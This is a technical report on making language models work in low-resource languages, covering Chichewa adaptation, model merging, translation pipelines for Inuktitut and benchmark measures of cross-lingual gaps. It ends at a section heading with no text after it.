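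Better general models make it easier to produce instruction data for languages they can already write to some extent. In 2025 Keita and colleagues tried three models and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a basic grasp of Zarma, while the others wrote less coherently. Current models may do better and could draft more of the data for such languages. Zamir and colleagues found no large human-written set for their Chichewa model, so they combined the 688 Aya pairs with translations from English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, which made their data depend partly on translation quality. For a language that no model can write, the first pairs have to come from people.

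## What does it take to make a model work in one low-resource language?

Training an existing model on a few hundred million tokens of text, much of it machine-generated, can make it far better at a low-resource language, provided it already has a little ability in that language. If it has almost none, a separate translation system usually works better.

In the Microsoft study that the four resource tiers come from, Zamir and colleagues tried both routes. They adapted models to Chichewa and Māori with a method they call Bring Your Own Language, and they built a translation system for Inuktitut.

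### Choosing a starting point

Chichewa has too little text to train a model from scratch, so the team looked for an open model that could already process some Chichewa. They had each candidate translate 1,250 English sentences into Chichewa and back, then compared the results with the originals using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences that two texts share. Google's Gemma 3 scored 11.0, while the Llama and Qwen models scored about 3.

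Among translation systems, Microsoft's Azure Translator scored highest on the same test with 44.9, ahead of Google Translate with 42.4 and GPT-4o with 34.0. The team therefore adapted Gemma 3 and used Azure to produce training text. A round-trip test is cheap because it needs no Chichewa speakers, but it can miss errors in the Chichewa, because a system that uses the same wrong word in both directions still gets the original sentence back.

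### Text for continued pretraining

For continued pretraining, the team mixed equal amounts of three kinds of text: Chichewa web pages from FineWeb2, educational web pages in English, and Azure's Chichewa translations of such English pages. They included the English to keep the model from forgetting what it knew. The Chichewa mixture came to about 433 million tokens, so only about 144 million came from the Chichewa web pages. The Māori mixture came to about 745 million tokens.

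Before training, GPT-5 rewrote the Chichewa pages, and a smaller version of it rewrote the English ones. The instructions were to fix the grammar, put the ideas in a logical order, remove toxic passages and leave quotations from scripture untouched. The new text could be up to 40% longer than the original but not shorter. Rewriting cleans up messy pages, but the model then learns partly from GPT-5's Chichewa, including its mistakes.

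The team trained models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, each for four passes through the text. With the 4-billion-parameter model, they also added the ingredients one by one. The table shows average scores on the Chichewa and English tests.

| Text used in continued pretraining | Chichewa | English |
|---|---|---|
| None (Gemma 3) | 40.0 | 65.2 |
| Chichewa web pages | 48.8 | 64.6 |
| The same pages, rewritten | 49.4 | 65.2 |
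| Rewritten Chichewa and English | 49.6 | 65.4 |
| All of these plus translated text | 51.8 | 65.3 |

Unedited web pages account for about three quarters of the improvement in Chichewa. Rewriting those pages added less than a point, which could be chance. Translated text added 2.2 points, but nine of the 12 Chichewa tests are Azure translations, so the gain may only reflect the model learning Azure's style. On the three tests that professional translators prepared, the translated text still added roughly one to three points.

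LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only added parameters, reached at most 49.6 on the full mixture, so the team retrained all of the model's parameters.

### Instruction tuning and merging

The instruction tuning data for Chichewa had about 720,000 examples and 439 million tokens, slightly more than the text for continued pretraining. Nearly half the examples were in English, from an open collection called SmolTalk2, and nearly half were Azure's translations of examples from the same collection. The 688 Aya pairs by Chichewa speakers made up about one in a thousand examples. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 51.8 in Chichewa after continued pretraining alone and 50.5 after instruction tuning. These scores are not directly comparable because many of the tests before tuning included solved examples in the prompt, and the tests after tuning did not.

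The resulting specialist was good at Chichewa but had become worse at many other languages. To repair this, the team merged it with the version of Gemma 3 that Google had instruction-tuned. Merging combines the parameters of several models by simple arithmetic, with no further training:

M = G_pre + a(G_tuned − G_pre) + b(E − G_pre)

Each capital letter stands for all the parameters of one model. G_pre is Gemma 3 after pretraining only, G_tuned is Google's instruction-tuned version, E is the Chichewa specialist, and M is the merged model. The first bracket is the change Google's tuning made to each parameter, and the second is the change the Chichewa training made. The numbers a and b set how much of each change to add. Adding the changes together works because both models started from G_pre, so each parameter still has much the same function in both.

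The team tried only weights a and b that add up to 1, so G_pre cancels out and the merged model is a weighted average of the other two. They chose 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b, so a parameter that is 1 in Google's model and 2 in the specialist becomes 1.6. The table shows how b affected the average scores of the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Weight of the Chichewa specialist (b) | Chichewa | English |
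|---|---|---|
| 0 (Google's model) | 36.9 | 60.4 |
| 0.3 | 44.5 | 66.4 |
| 0.6 | 50.9 | 65.3 |
| 0.7 | 51.7 | 63.8 |
| 1 (specialist) | 50.5 | 60.1 |

In both languages, the chosen mixture outperformed the two models it combined. It also recovered most of the performance that the specialist model had lost in other languages. But it scored 55.5% on a programming test, compared with 68.9% for Google's model, a drop the averages don't show. The 12-billion-parameter model lost only about one point on that test.

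Merging also restored much of the safety training. On an English test of recognising hateful statements, Google's 4-billion-parameter model scored 81.5%, the specialist 42.5% and the merged model 77.6%. Zamir and colleagues did not test safety in Chichewa, and they warn that merging is unlikely to guarantee safe behaviour in that language.

*Soro* (2026), a project to build a Tajik chatbot, follows a similar recipe of continued pretraining, further tuning and linear merging.

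### What the adapted models can do

Zamir and colleagues report an average gain of about 12 percentage points over strong multilingual models on the 12 tests. The table compares instruction-tuned models in Chichewa. Professional translators prepared both individual tests shown, and random guessing would score 25% on each.

| Model | Parameters | Average of 12 tests | General knowledge | Reading comprehension |
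|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 8 billion | 35.7 | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 36.9 | 45.4 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 3, adapted | 4 billion | 50.9 | 53.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 44.5 | 55.0 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3, adapted | 12 billion | 55.5 | 66.2 | 62.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 49.9 | 62.6 | 52.7 |

The smaller adapted model slightly beat the ordinary 27-billion-parameter Gemma on average and in reading comprehension, but was nine points behind in general knowledge. A larger model can use more facts learned in English, but understanding a Chichewa passage depends more on training on Chichewa text. The results for Māori were similar, with the 4-billion-parameter model's average rising from 37.0 to 48.4.

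A version of GPT-5 also judged the models' answers to 1,000 reading questions. It rated the adapted 12-billion-parameter Chichewa model's answers above those of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma in 66.5% of cases, and above GPT-4o's in 49.1%. Since GPT-5 had rewritten the training text, it may favour answers that resemble its own writing. The study reports no ratings by speakers of Chichewa or Māori. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now an old model to compare against.

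### How far a close relative helps

Most of the improvement in Chichewa came from Chichewa text. Luxembourgish is a good test of whether a language needs less text of its own when it has a close relative with many speakers. It has about 400,000 speakers, is closely related to German, borrows many words from French and uses the Latin alphabet. It is also the national language of a rich country and has its own news sites.

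Even so, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* that large commercial models are noticeably less fluent in Luxembourgish than in neighbouring languages and often confuse it with German. They regard Luxembourgish as close to the best case for transfer to a low-resource language. They acknowledge that they infer this from the language's circumstances and have not measured it, but it suggests that more isolated languages will do worse.

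Much of the data labelled Luxembourgish is in other languages. Philippy and colleagues ran language identification on four public collections of sentence pairs in English and Luxembourgish. In CCMatrix, the largest, 99.4% of the "Luxembourgish" sentences were in another language, so a developer who used it without filtering it could train a model on almost no Luxembourgish. The share in other languages was 70.1% in KDE4, 21.4% in NLLB's data and 0.8% in WikiMatrix.

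The group got better pairs from a Luxembourgish news publisher that also writes in French and English. Its articles in the three languages are on separate websites and are often not exact translations, so automatic tools had failed to match them. The researchers first paired articles with similar content published within three days of each other, then looked for matching sentences.

The researchers also improved on the reverse-instruction method, in which a model writes a request to fit an existing text. Models wrote poor requests in Luxembourgish, so the researchers had them write the requests in English, French or German and kept the Luxembourgish texts as the answers. Models did better with these pairs as examples in the prompt than with examples entirely in Luxembourgish, because the high-resource language made the task clear and the Luxembourgish text showed what the answer should sound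 like.

### Going through English

Inuktitut has so little text that a model trained on it directly would produce nonsense. Zamir and colleagues therefore used translate-test, which sends both the question and the answer through translation software.

They trained a small translation model for each direction. Most of the data was 1.3 million sentence pairs from the proceedings of Nunavut's legislature, which exist in both languages. The territory's government supplied about 30,000 more from news articles and children's books. For translation into Inuktitut, they added pairs through back-translation. An early model translated 70,000 Inuktitut sentences from the web into English, and the final model learned to translate that English back into the original Inuktitut. The early model's mistakes therefore appeared only in the input, while the final model learned to produce sentences people had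 written.

The new system averaged 32.8 BLEU across the test sets when translating into English, compared with 29.2 for Azure and 14.8 for GPT-5 with five examples in its prompt. It averaged 16.3 when translating into Inuktitut, compared with 11.9 for Azure and about 5.6 for GPT-5. Part of the difference between directions comes from Inuktitut's long words, because a nearly correct word earns no credit in BLEU. Subject matter also affected quality, and the system's into-English score was 40.2 on legislative debates but only 26.7 on children's books.

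The team then gave three GPT models a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell by more than 50% when the questions were in Inuktitut instead of English. Translating the Inuktitut questions into English before asking them raised accuracy by 14.6 points for GPT-4o, 14.4 for GPT-4.1 and 11.5 for GPT-5, but all three models still scored well below their results on the English test.

A user would probably gain less than this, because the test only requires choosing between given answers, while a user also needs the reply translated into Inuktitut, which is the harder direction. If each translation preserves the crucial detail 90% of the time and the model answers correctly 90% of the time, the user gets a correct answer only about 73% of the time. The model also cannot detect an error in the first translation, so if a farmer asks about maize and the translator writes "millet",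 the model may give good advice about the wrong crop.

Even accurate translation can lose important distinctions. Chichewa has a familiar word for "you", *iwe*, and a respectful one, *inu*, but English doesn't distinguish them. The local name of a pest may become a general word such as "worm", which is too vague for the model to recommend a treatment. Running three systems in turn can also slow the response. Many languages with little text are mainly spoken, so a useful service would also need speech recognition before the first translation and speech synthesis after the second, and both can add errors.

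### When translation is the better route

Translate-test makes sense when a translation system understands the language much better than the general model does. The specialised translator scored more than twice as high as GPT-5 on translation from Inuktitut into English. Translation adds little when the general model already understands the language well.

In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) compared two ways for a model to answer 50 hand-translated questions in Kazakh and Mongolian. The model either answered directly or translated the question into English, answered it and translated the answer back. The scores combine accuracy, fluency and completeness, and are given as a percentage of the maximum.

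| Models | English | Kazakh, direct | Kazakh, through English | Mongolian, direct | Mongolian, through English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 79.7 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

Going through English helped the two Chinese models slightly but did not help the first group. It also made answers shorter. In Kazakh, the first group averaged 130 words when answering directly and 80 when going through English. With only 50 questions and another model doing most of the grading, differences of one or two points mean little.

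Cohere's Aya Expanse supports 23 languages, and neither Kazakh nor Mongolian is among them. In the study, it often replied in Kyrgyz, a close relative of Kazakh, and its Mongolian was garbled. Beibitkhan calls it "multilingual in name only" because it was supposedly designed for more than 100 languages, but the paper cited for that figure is about Aya-101, an earlier model. Cohere had already reduced the number of languages with Aya 23, after finding that covering so many hurt Aya-101's performance, as Naufil notes. The result is therefore a warning that a model used outside its supported languages may reply in a related language instead of indicating that it cannot answer. Aya Expanse also accounts for over half of the study's average gap between English and the other two languages. Without it, the gap would be about 6 points for Kazakh instead of 14, and 8 for Mongolian instead of 17.

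A third option is to give the model both the original and a translation. *LiRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Alibaba, uses four open models to translate each text into English. A small trained component then picks one version, using scores for meaning, emotion and tone. The main model receives one internal representation of the original text and another of the chosen translation, so a detail lost in one may survive in the other.

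The researchers proved a limit on how far errors can carry through:

‖z − z\*‖ ≤ ε₁ + C√(2ε₂)

Here z is the combined representation, and z\* is the one a perfect translation would give. ε₁ is the largest distance between the representation of a text and that of its translation, ε₂ is the most meaning the translation can lose, and C is a constant. The bound is useful only if ε₁ and ε₂ are small, but both are likely to be largest in languages with little text.

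LiRA improved only slightly on strong models, and a small team would have to take on a complex system to get those gains. Compared with Qwen3-14B, it raised accuracy from 89.1% to 89.2% on school mathematics in ten languages, and from 61.5% to 62.0% on common-sense questions in 16. In Swahili, mathematics accuracy stayed at 78.0%. LiRA helped more with judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, raising the score from 71.6 to 75.0. Removing any one of four main parts of the system lowered mathematics accuracy to between 81.2% and 87.7%, below Qwen3 on its own.

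### One language, one region or the next general model

Training a one-language model takes little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. The 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model would have needed about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single modern data-centre chip can do in a few days. Rewriting and translating hundreds of millions of tokens probably cost more than the training, and checking the results with speakers would add to the cost.

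Upkeep is a bigger problem, because Google has already replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4, and the Chichewa specialist does not benefit from the improvements. The team cannot add the old changes to the new model, because merging works only between models with a common ancestor. They would have to repeat the training, and teams working on other languages would have to do the same. The merged model also keeps Gemma's tokenizer, so adaptation does not reduce the token premium.

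Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in *Efficient Low-Resource Language Adaptation via Multi-Source Dynamic Logit Fusion*, propose TriMix, a method that combines the next-token scores of several models as they generate an answer. A small model, given continued pretraining in the language, supplies knowledge of it, and a large model supplies general ability. The weight given to each model has to change during generation, because a large model that is weak in the language can otherwise outweigh the small one. The large model needs no further training, but every answer requires running several models.

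A family of regional models spreads the upkeep over many languages. Cohere's *Tiny Aya*, from February 2026, covers 70 languages and is small enough to run on a phone, so a farmer could use it without an internet connection. One version specialises in West Asian and African languages, another in South Asian ones, and a third in those of Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. But in grammar tests of models with up to 9 billion parameters, Chen and Jumelet found that Tiny Aya was strongest in the languages with the most text and did worse than its competitors in low- and mid-resource ones. Cohere Labs says the licence also forbids commercial use, so a Malawian company would need a separate agreement to build a paid service on it.

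Designing a model for a region from the start lets developers also build a tokenizer that keeps token premiums low, as the developers of India's Sarvam did.

Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions, offers the most control. Its developers emphasise transparency and have made the training reproducible, so a government or university can inspect and rebuild it. Although Apertus covers a very wide range of languages, it is not good at Chichewa, where its 8-billion-parameter version scored slightly below a Gemma model half its size. Its openness makes it a good candidate for further training, which it would still need to work well in Chichewa.

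Waiting for better general models costs a local team nothing and can work. Enlarging Gemma 3 from 4 to 27 billion parameters raised its average Chichewa score by 13 points, almost as much as adapting the small version did. Beibitkhan's results suggest that for a language like Kazakh, the strongest commercial models are already good enough to make a specialized model hard to justify on quality alone. But GPT-5 still lost more than half its accuracy in Inuktitut. A team that waits also has no say over which languages a company supports, what it charges or when it withdraws a model.

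Text and tests remain useful when new models come out. Zamir and colleagues released professional translations of a general-knowledge test in Chichewa, Māori and Inuktitut, which anyone can use to check a new model. A Malawian team with a small budget could start by running that test on current models, and train its own only if none of them does well enough. Paying to collect good Chichewa text would be useful in either case.

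## How large is the gap between languages now?

On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the strongest models now do almost as well in many other languages as in English, including Yoruba, a low-resource language. The gap is still wide for many smaller models, and for speech recognition, long tasks, and writing in languages with very little text. Most languages don't have any tests to measure the gap.

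The current version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers, gives scores on Global-MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 42 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score. Fable 5.2 is the strongest of the four current models in the table, and Haiku 5.5 is the smallest. The last two columns come from an earlier version of the page and cover models from 2025.

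| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 4.1 (2025) | Haiku 4.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 92.4% |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 87.0% | 80.3% | 52.7% |

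Anthropic changed the question translations and the settings between the two versions, so the old and new columns are not strictly comparable. But those changes alone are unlikely to explain Haiku's rise in Yoruba from 52.7% to 87.0%.

A small difference in relative score can mean many more mistakes. If both current models got 10 questions in a hundred wrong in English, Fable 5.2 would get about 11 wrong in Yoruba and Haiku 5.5 about 22.

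The test conditions were also favourable. Anthropic ran the current models at the highest effort setting, which lets them reason at length before answering and costs more than ordinary use. It also excluded questions that safety filters blocked or the model did not answer, which made up at most 1.7% of the questions for each score. This maximum is slightly larger than Fable 5.2's gap in Yoruba, so if the model left more questions unanswered in Yoruba than in English, the table understates the gap. The table covers 14 languages besides English, but not Chichewa.

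OpenAI published a similar table for GPT-5 in 2025. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, the reasoning version did slightly better than an older OpenAI model in Swahili and Yoruba, and slightly worse in Arabic and several European languages. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmnilingualGAIA2* that the document OpenAI released with GPT-5.4 gave no multilingual results.

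### Measuring transfer

The accuracy gap between two languages can grow even when a model has not become worse at using the weaker one. Suppose a model is 80% as likely to answer any given question correctly in Swahili as in English. If it gets 20% right in English, it gets 16% right in Swahili, a gap of 4 points. If a better version with the same ratio gets 90% right in English, it gets 72% right in Swahili, a gap of 18 points. Swahili accuracy has more than quadrupled, but only because the model is better in general, so the increase overstates how much its command of Swahili has improved.

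To separate general ability from cross-lingual transfer, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, propose the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score. Their study at Google DeepMind covers 20 models and three tests:

- MGSMv2 has school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages.
- MMLU-ProX-Lite has 588 difficult exam questions, many with ten options, in English and 28 other languages.
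- ECLeKTic asks about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of its 12 languages. The model has to answer in the other 11 without searching the web.

The researchers put each question to a model ten times in each language. Let s be the share of correct answers in English (or, for ECLeKTic, in the language of the article), and t the average share in the other languages. They plot t against s for all the questions and fit a straight line through the origin, t = m·s. The HAT score is twice the area under that line:

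HAT = 2 ∫₀¹ m·s ds = m, where m = Σ sᵢtᵢ / Σ sᵢ²

The sums run over the questions. The area weights every level of difficulty from 0 to 1 equally, so a model doesn't score higher just because it finds more of the questions easy. Perfect transfer scores 1, usually written as 100. Both versions of the model in the Swahili example score 80.

The study's clearest example is Google's Gemma 3 on MMLU-ProX-Lite. Each English score here is the published accuracy in other languages plus the published gap.

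| Gemma 3 model | English | Other languages | Gap in points | Other languages as a share of English | HAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 16.9% | 14.2% | 2.7 | 84% | 58.4 |
| 4 billion | 28.2% | 24.6% | 3.6 | 87% | 67.5 |
| 12 billion | 41.9% | 34.9% | 7.0 | 83% | 71.6 |
| 27 billion | 45.8% | 39.4% | 6.4 | 86% | 77.2 |

The largest model has a wider gap between languages than the smallest, but a much better HAT score. The share of the English score, the measure Anthropic uses, is nearly the same for both. With so many options per question, the smallest model scores not far above guessing in any language, and lucky guesses raise its average outside English. HAT depends mostly on the questions a model reliably gets right in English, and the smallest model often gets those wrong in other languages. Guessing matters much less for a model as accurate as Fable 5.2, so Anthropic's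 percentages are a reasonable guide.

HAT also has drawbacks. It requires ten runs per question, and its margins of error are wide for weak models. On ECLeKTic, the smallest Gemma model's score could be anywhere from 35 to 61. Like any score, a HAT score also rises if the test questions have leaked into a model's training data.

### Progress with size and over time

Gemma 3's accuracy in languages other than English nearly tripled between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models, but its HAT score rose by only about a third. The score rose slowly partly because small models transfer better than their accuracy suggests. Across the three tests, the four smallest models that Bajpai and colleagues highlight had HAT scores between 48 and 83.

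How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than its size. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, OpenAI's open model with 20 billion parameters scored 88.9, ahead of Gemma 3 with 27 billion and a Qwen model with 30 billion, which scored 74.8. Reasoning before answering also helps. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 97.5 to 88.9 on MMLU-ProX-Lite and from 81.7 to 60.4 on ECLeKTic. At least 95% of the reasoning was in English, whatever the language of the question. On ECLeKTic, the reasoning was 15% to 19% longer when the question was not in the language of its source article, which makes the answer more expensive.

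The researchers compared models whose knowledge ends before January 2025 with later ones. The median HAT score rose from 91 to 98 on the mathematics problems, from 73 to 88 on the exam questions and from 65 to 75 on the Wikipedia facts. Their main analysis shows a larger rise on the exam questions, from 75 to 93, but it groups some later models, including Claude Opus 4.7, with the older ones because the later models' results fit the older trend.

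Models have little room left to improve on the mathematics and exam tests, which can no longer distinguish the best ones. Gemini 3 Flash had HAT scores of 99.6 and 98.8 on them, and it did slightly better on the exam questions in other languages than in English. On ECLeKTic, the highest score was 84.6, and transfer averaged 79 between languages with the same script and 62 between languages with different scripts. Script made almost no difference on the other two tests. A model can apply the same reasoning in any language it understands, but to recall a fact it may have to recognise a name it has seen only in another alphabet.

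These results are weak evidence about low-resource languages. All 12 languages in ECLeKTic have plenty of text. MMLU-ProX-Lite includes Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, but its average covers 28 languages, so a score 28 points lower in Wolof would lower the average by only one point.

### Translation errors and longer tasks

Most multilingual tests are translated from English, and translation errors can make a model seem worse than it is. Bajpai and colleagues used a corrected version of a mathematics test because the original contained translation errors that distorted the gap. Translation can also hide a gap. Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSEA*, warn that even professional translations may favour models trained on a lot of translated text, since the test then resembles their training data more than a user's own words would.

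Caciolai and colleagues at Meta estimated how much of a measured gap comes from translation. They tested AI agents on a simulated phone with e-mail, a calendar and other apps, and used software to translate the tasks and the phone's contents from English into ten high-resource languages. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of tasks in English and 73.6% in the other languages, and GPT-5.4 solved 68.4% and 58.5%. The widest gap among the seven agents was 18.4 points, for a Qwen model.

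One task was to find events whose titles begin with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" with a word for job titles, and Claude failed all three attempts in each. It succeeded every time in English and Indonesian. The researchers attributed 55% of Claude's gap to the model, 35% to translation and 10% to the software that graded the answers. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of a sample of these judgements. The model's share is a real gap, even though these languages are among the best supported in the world.

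The gap also depends on how reliable an agent has to be, and a person who asks one to send an invitation usually wants it to work the first time. For Claude, the gap was 9.1 points when one success in three attempts was enough, 14.0 on a single attempt and 17.5 when all three attempts had to succeed.

Caciolai and colleagues also found that the gap grew with size among four Qwen 3.5 models, from 8.1 points in the smallest to 12.7 in the largest, and they conclude that larger models do not close it. As with Gemma, though, the gap in points can mislead. Based on their averages, the other languages reached about 55% of the English score in the smallest model and 60% in the largest, so their relative performance improved slightly.

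### Cheaper and open models

*DeepSEA*, from Google Research, shows how much the gap depends on the model. Professional translators prepared five kinds of task in 12 Southeast Asian languages, eight of which Han and colleagues class as low-resource: Burmese, Cebuano, Ilocano, Javanese, Khmer, Lao, Malay and Sundanese. The table compares English with the average for those eight. The last column is an automatic estimate of errors in translation from English, where lower is better.

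| Model | Maths, English | Maths, low-resource | Science, English | Science, low-resource | Translation errors, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 96.4% | 86.5% | 86.1% | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 95.4% | 84.9% | 82.6% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4% | 92.8% | 85.3% | 83.3% | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0% | 83.6% | 79.2% | 71.5% | 6.1 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 96.0% | 83.8% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 6.0 |
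| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6% | 38.8% | 52.0% | 24.5% | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2% | 36.2% | 68.2% | 49.2% | 17.6 |

In mathematics, the three commercial models score less than four points lower in the low-resource languages than in English, while the two smallest open models lose about half their score or more. Qwen2.5 is six points behind Gemini in English but fails nearly two thirds of the problems in the low-resource languages, which an organisation that chose it after testing in English would not expect. SEA-LION, which its developers adapted to the region, does no better than the general-purpose Gemma 3 of the same size.

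Flash is Google's cheaper line of models, so a low price does not always mean a wide gap. The open models in the table are now old. In Bajpai and colleagues' study, the newer Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters had a HAT score of 84.7 on the exam questions, compared with 77.2 for the largest Gemma 3. But the smallest Gemma 4, designed for phones and similar devices, scored 59.3, about the same as the smallest Gemma 3. People who need a free model that works offline have therefore benefited much less from recent progress.

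Some of the errors come from confusing related languages. In Ilocano, a language of the northern Philippines, *lawas* means "week", but in Cebuano it means "body". Han and colleagues found that some models responded to Ilocano arithmetic problems about weeks by reasoning about physical health.

### Writing

Test suites for African languages, such as AfroBench, measure writing as well as understanding. Azime and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0, now an old model, sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translation was harder because the model also had to write in the language.

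*DeepSEA* included a summarising task scored by similarity to summaries written by people. Gemini 3.7 Flash did almost as well in the low-resource languages (36.2) as in English (37.4), while Llama 3.1 fell from 34.8 in English to 21.5 in the low-resource languages. SEA-LION improved by 4.4 points in the low-resource languages when it wrote the summary in English and then translated it, which suggests that it was better at reading those languages than at writing them.

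The problems are far worse in languages with almost no text. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) measured how often a model writing in six languages used words from another language. These words made up less than 3% of the text in the languages with a moderate amount of training data, but 84% in Hitu, a small language of eastern Indonesia. Solved examples in the prompt lowered the Hitu figure to 61%, and a list of suitable words from a dictionary lowered it to 6%. A dictionary can therefore supply much of the missing vocabulary, but the sentences may still be ungrammatical.

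Writing quality is also hard to measure because model judges are unreliable. For Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.16 between model judges' and native speakers' scores for language quality, which could be due to chance. The model judges scored a small GPT-2 model slightly higher than a much larger Yandex model (2.66 to 2.56), while native speakers scored the Yandex model much higher (3.82 to 2.33).

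*Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026) avoids using models as judges by comparing short sequences in an answer with those in a pool of reference answers. Its ranking of models agreed with a native speaker's, but this check relied on one person, who had also written the questions. Models produced the reference answers, so the method still needs models that can write acceptable Khmer.

### Speech

For languages that are mainly spoken, the gap also depends on speech recognition. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 open speech recognition models in 39 African languages at Microsoft's research lab in Nairobi. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said.

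The eleven most accurate models all came from Meta. The best of them had median word error rates of 32% to 34%, and the others ranged up to 54%. The next most accurate model had a rate of 96%. A model trained on one language is not necessarily more accurate. Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026), in *Nufo*, assembled 174 hours of speech in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, and their best adapted model had a word error rate of 38%.

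If one word in three is wrong and the errors are independent, a system would transcribe all four words of the Chichewa farmer's question correctly only about one time in five. The farmer would get a useful answer more often than that. The top-ranked model got 34% of words wrong but only 9% of characters, so many wrong words were off by only a letter or two, and a language model could often correct them. Like BLEU, word error rates also penalize languages with long words more heavily.

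Conditions are usually worse in real use than in tests. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) therefore tests models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on unscripted African speech from ten sectors such as health and agriculture, and tests numbers and names separately. They report that current models still struggle with noisy and specialised speech. A misheard number could matter more to a farmer than several misspelled words, because it could change a pesticide dose.

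### Local knowledge

A model can be fluent in a language but have little knowledge of the people who speak it. *Global MMLU* (2024), the paper behind the test in Anthropic's table, separates questions that require knowledge of a particular culture from those that do not. A question about American law, for example, still tests knowledge of American law when it is translated into Yoruba.

Models can be less accurate on cultural questions than on culturally neutral ones, even in languages with plenty of text. *The Art of Asking* (2025) compared models tuned on different kinds of training prompts, using 200 questions of each kind in English, German and Spanish. With translated prompts, accuracy was 67.7% on the neutral questions and 60.5% on the cultural ones. Adapting the prompts to local culture raised these figures to 70.0% and 67.0%.

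Questions written from the start by members of a community are a better test. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) presents 296 questions about the proverbs, kinship, food, funerals and other customs of Igbo speakers, who number about 30 million in southern Nigeria. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. The researchers criticise an earlier cultural test for asking about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving.

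On multiple-choice questions about Igbo culture, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 99.0% in English and 46.1% in Igbo, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 1.1 points lower in Igbo than in English. When the models had to answer the same questions with short explanations, which a native speaker rated, most showed poor knowledge of Igbo culture in both languages. The near-perfect English scores had come largely from spotting the most plausible option. Switching to Igbo mainly worsened the models' writing rather than their knowledge.

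Every measure based on English scores can miss gaps in cultural knowledge. If a model can't answer questions about kola nuts in either English or Igbo, its language gap is zero, and it appears to treat both languages equally. The models in this study are old, and newer ones may do better, but the measure would still have this flaw. Uzor and colleagues also found that ratings by model judges matched people's ratings for the quality of the Igbo but not for cultural accuracy.

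### Languages and ways of writing without a test

Han and colleagues reviewed the main international tests of knowledge and reasoning and found that none included Cebuano, Ilocano or Sundanese, which have 60 million speakers between them. The tests that do cover these languages mostly involve translation, reading comprehension or sorting texts by topic. The reading test Belebele, one of the broadest, covers 122 languages and variants, while the world has roughly 7,000 languages. The size of the gap is unknown for most of the rest, which are also the languages in which a model is likely to be weakest.

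A test for a language may not cover all of its dialects. Translators generally write the standard form, while users write as they speak. Uzor and colleagues included material from Ebonyi, a Nigerian state whose dialect has little presence online, but few tests cover such dialects.

The scores also rarely cover people who mix languages. In the Igbo study, GPT-4o mini did slightly worse on prompts that combined English and Igbo than on prompts entirely in Igbo. Anthropic advises developers to submit text in a language's own script "rather than transliteration" for the best results. The 99% scores for Hindi and Bengali may therefore overstate performance for the many Indians who type these languages in Latin letters.

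## What does the gap do to the people who speak these languages?

People use AI less in countries whose main language is low-resource, but lower incomes and poorer infrastructure seem to explain most of the difference. Language may explain part of the rest. There is much less evidence about what happens to people who do use AI in these languages, and most of it comes from safety tests rather than real use.

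### Fewer users

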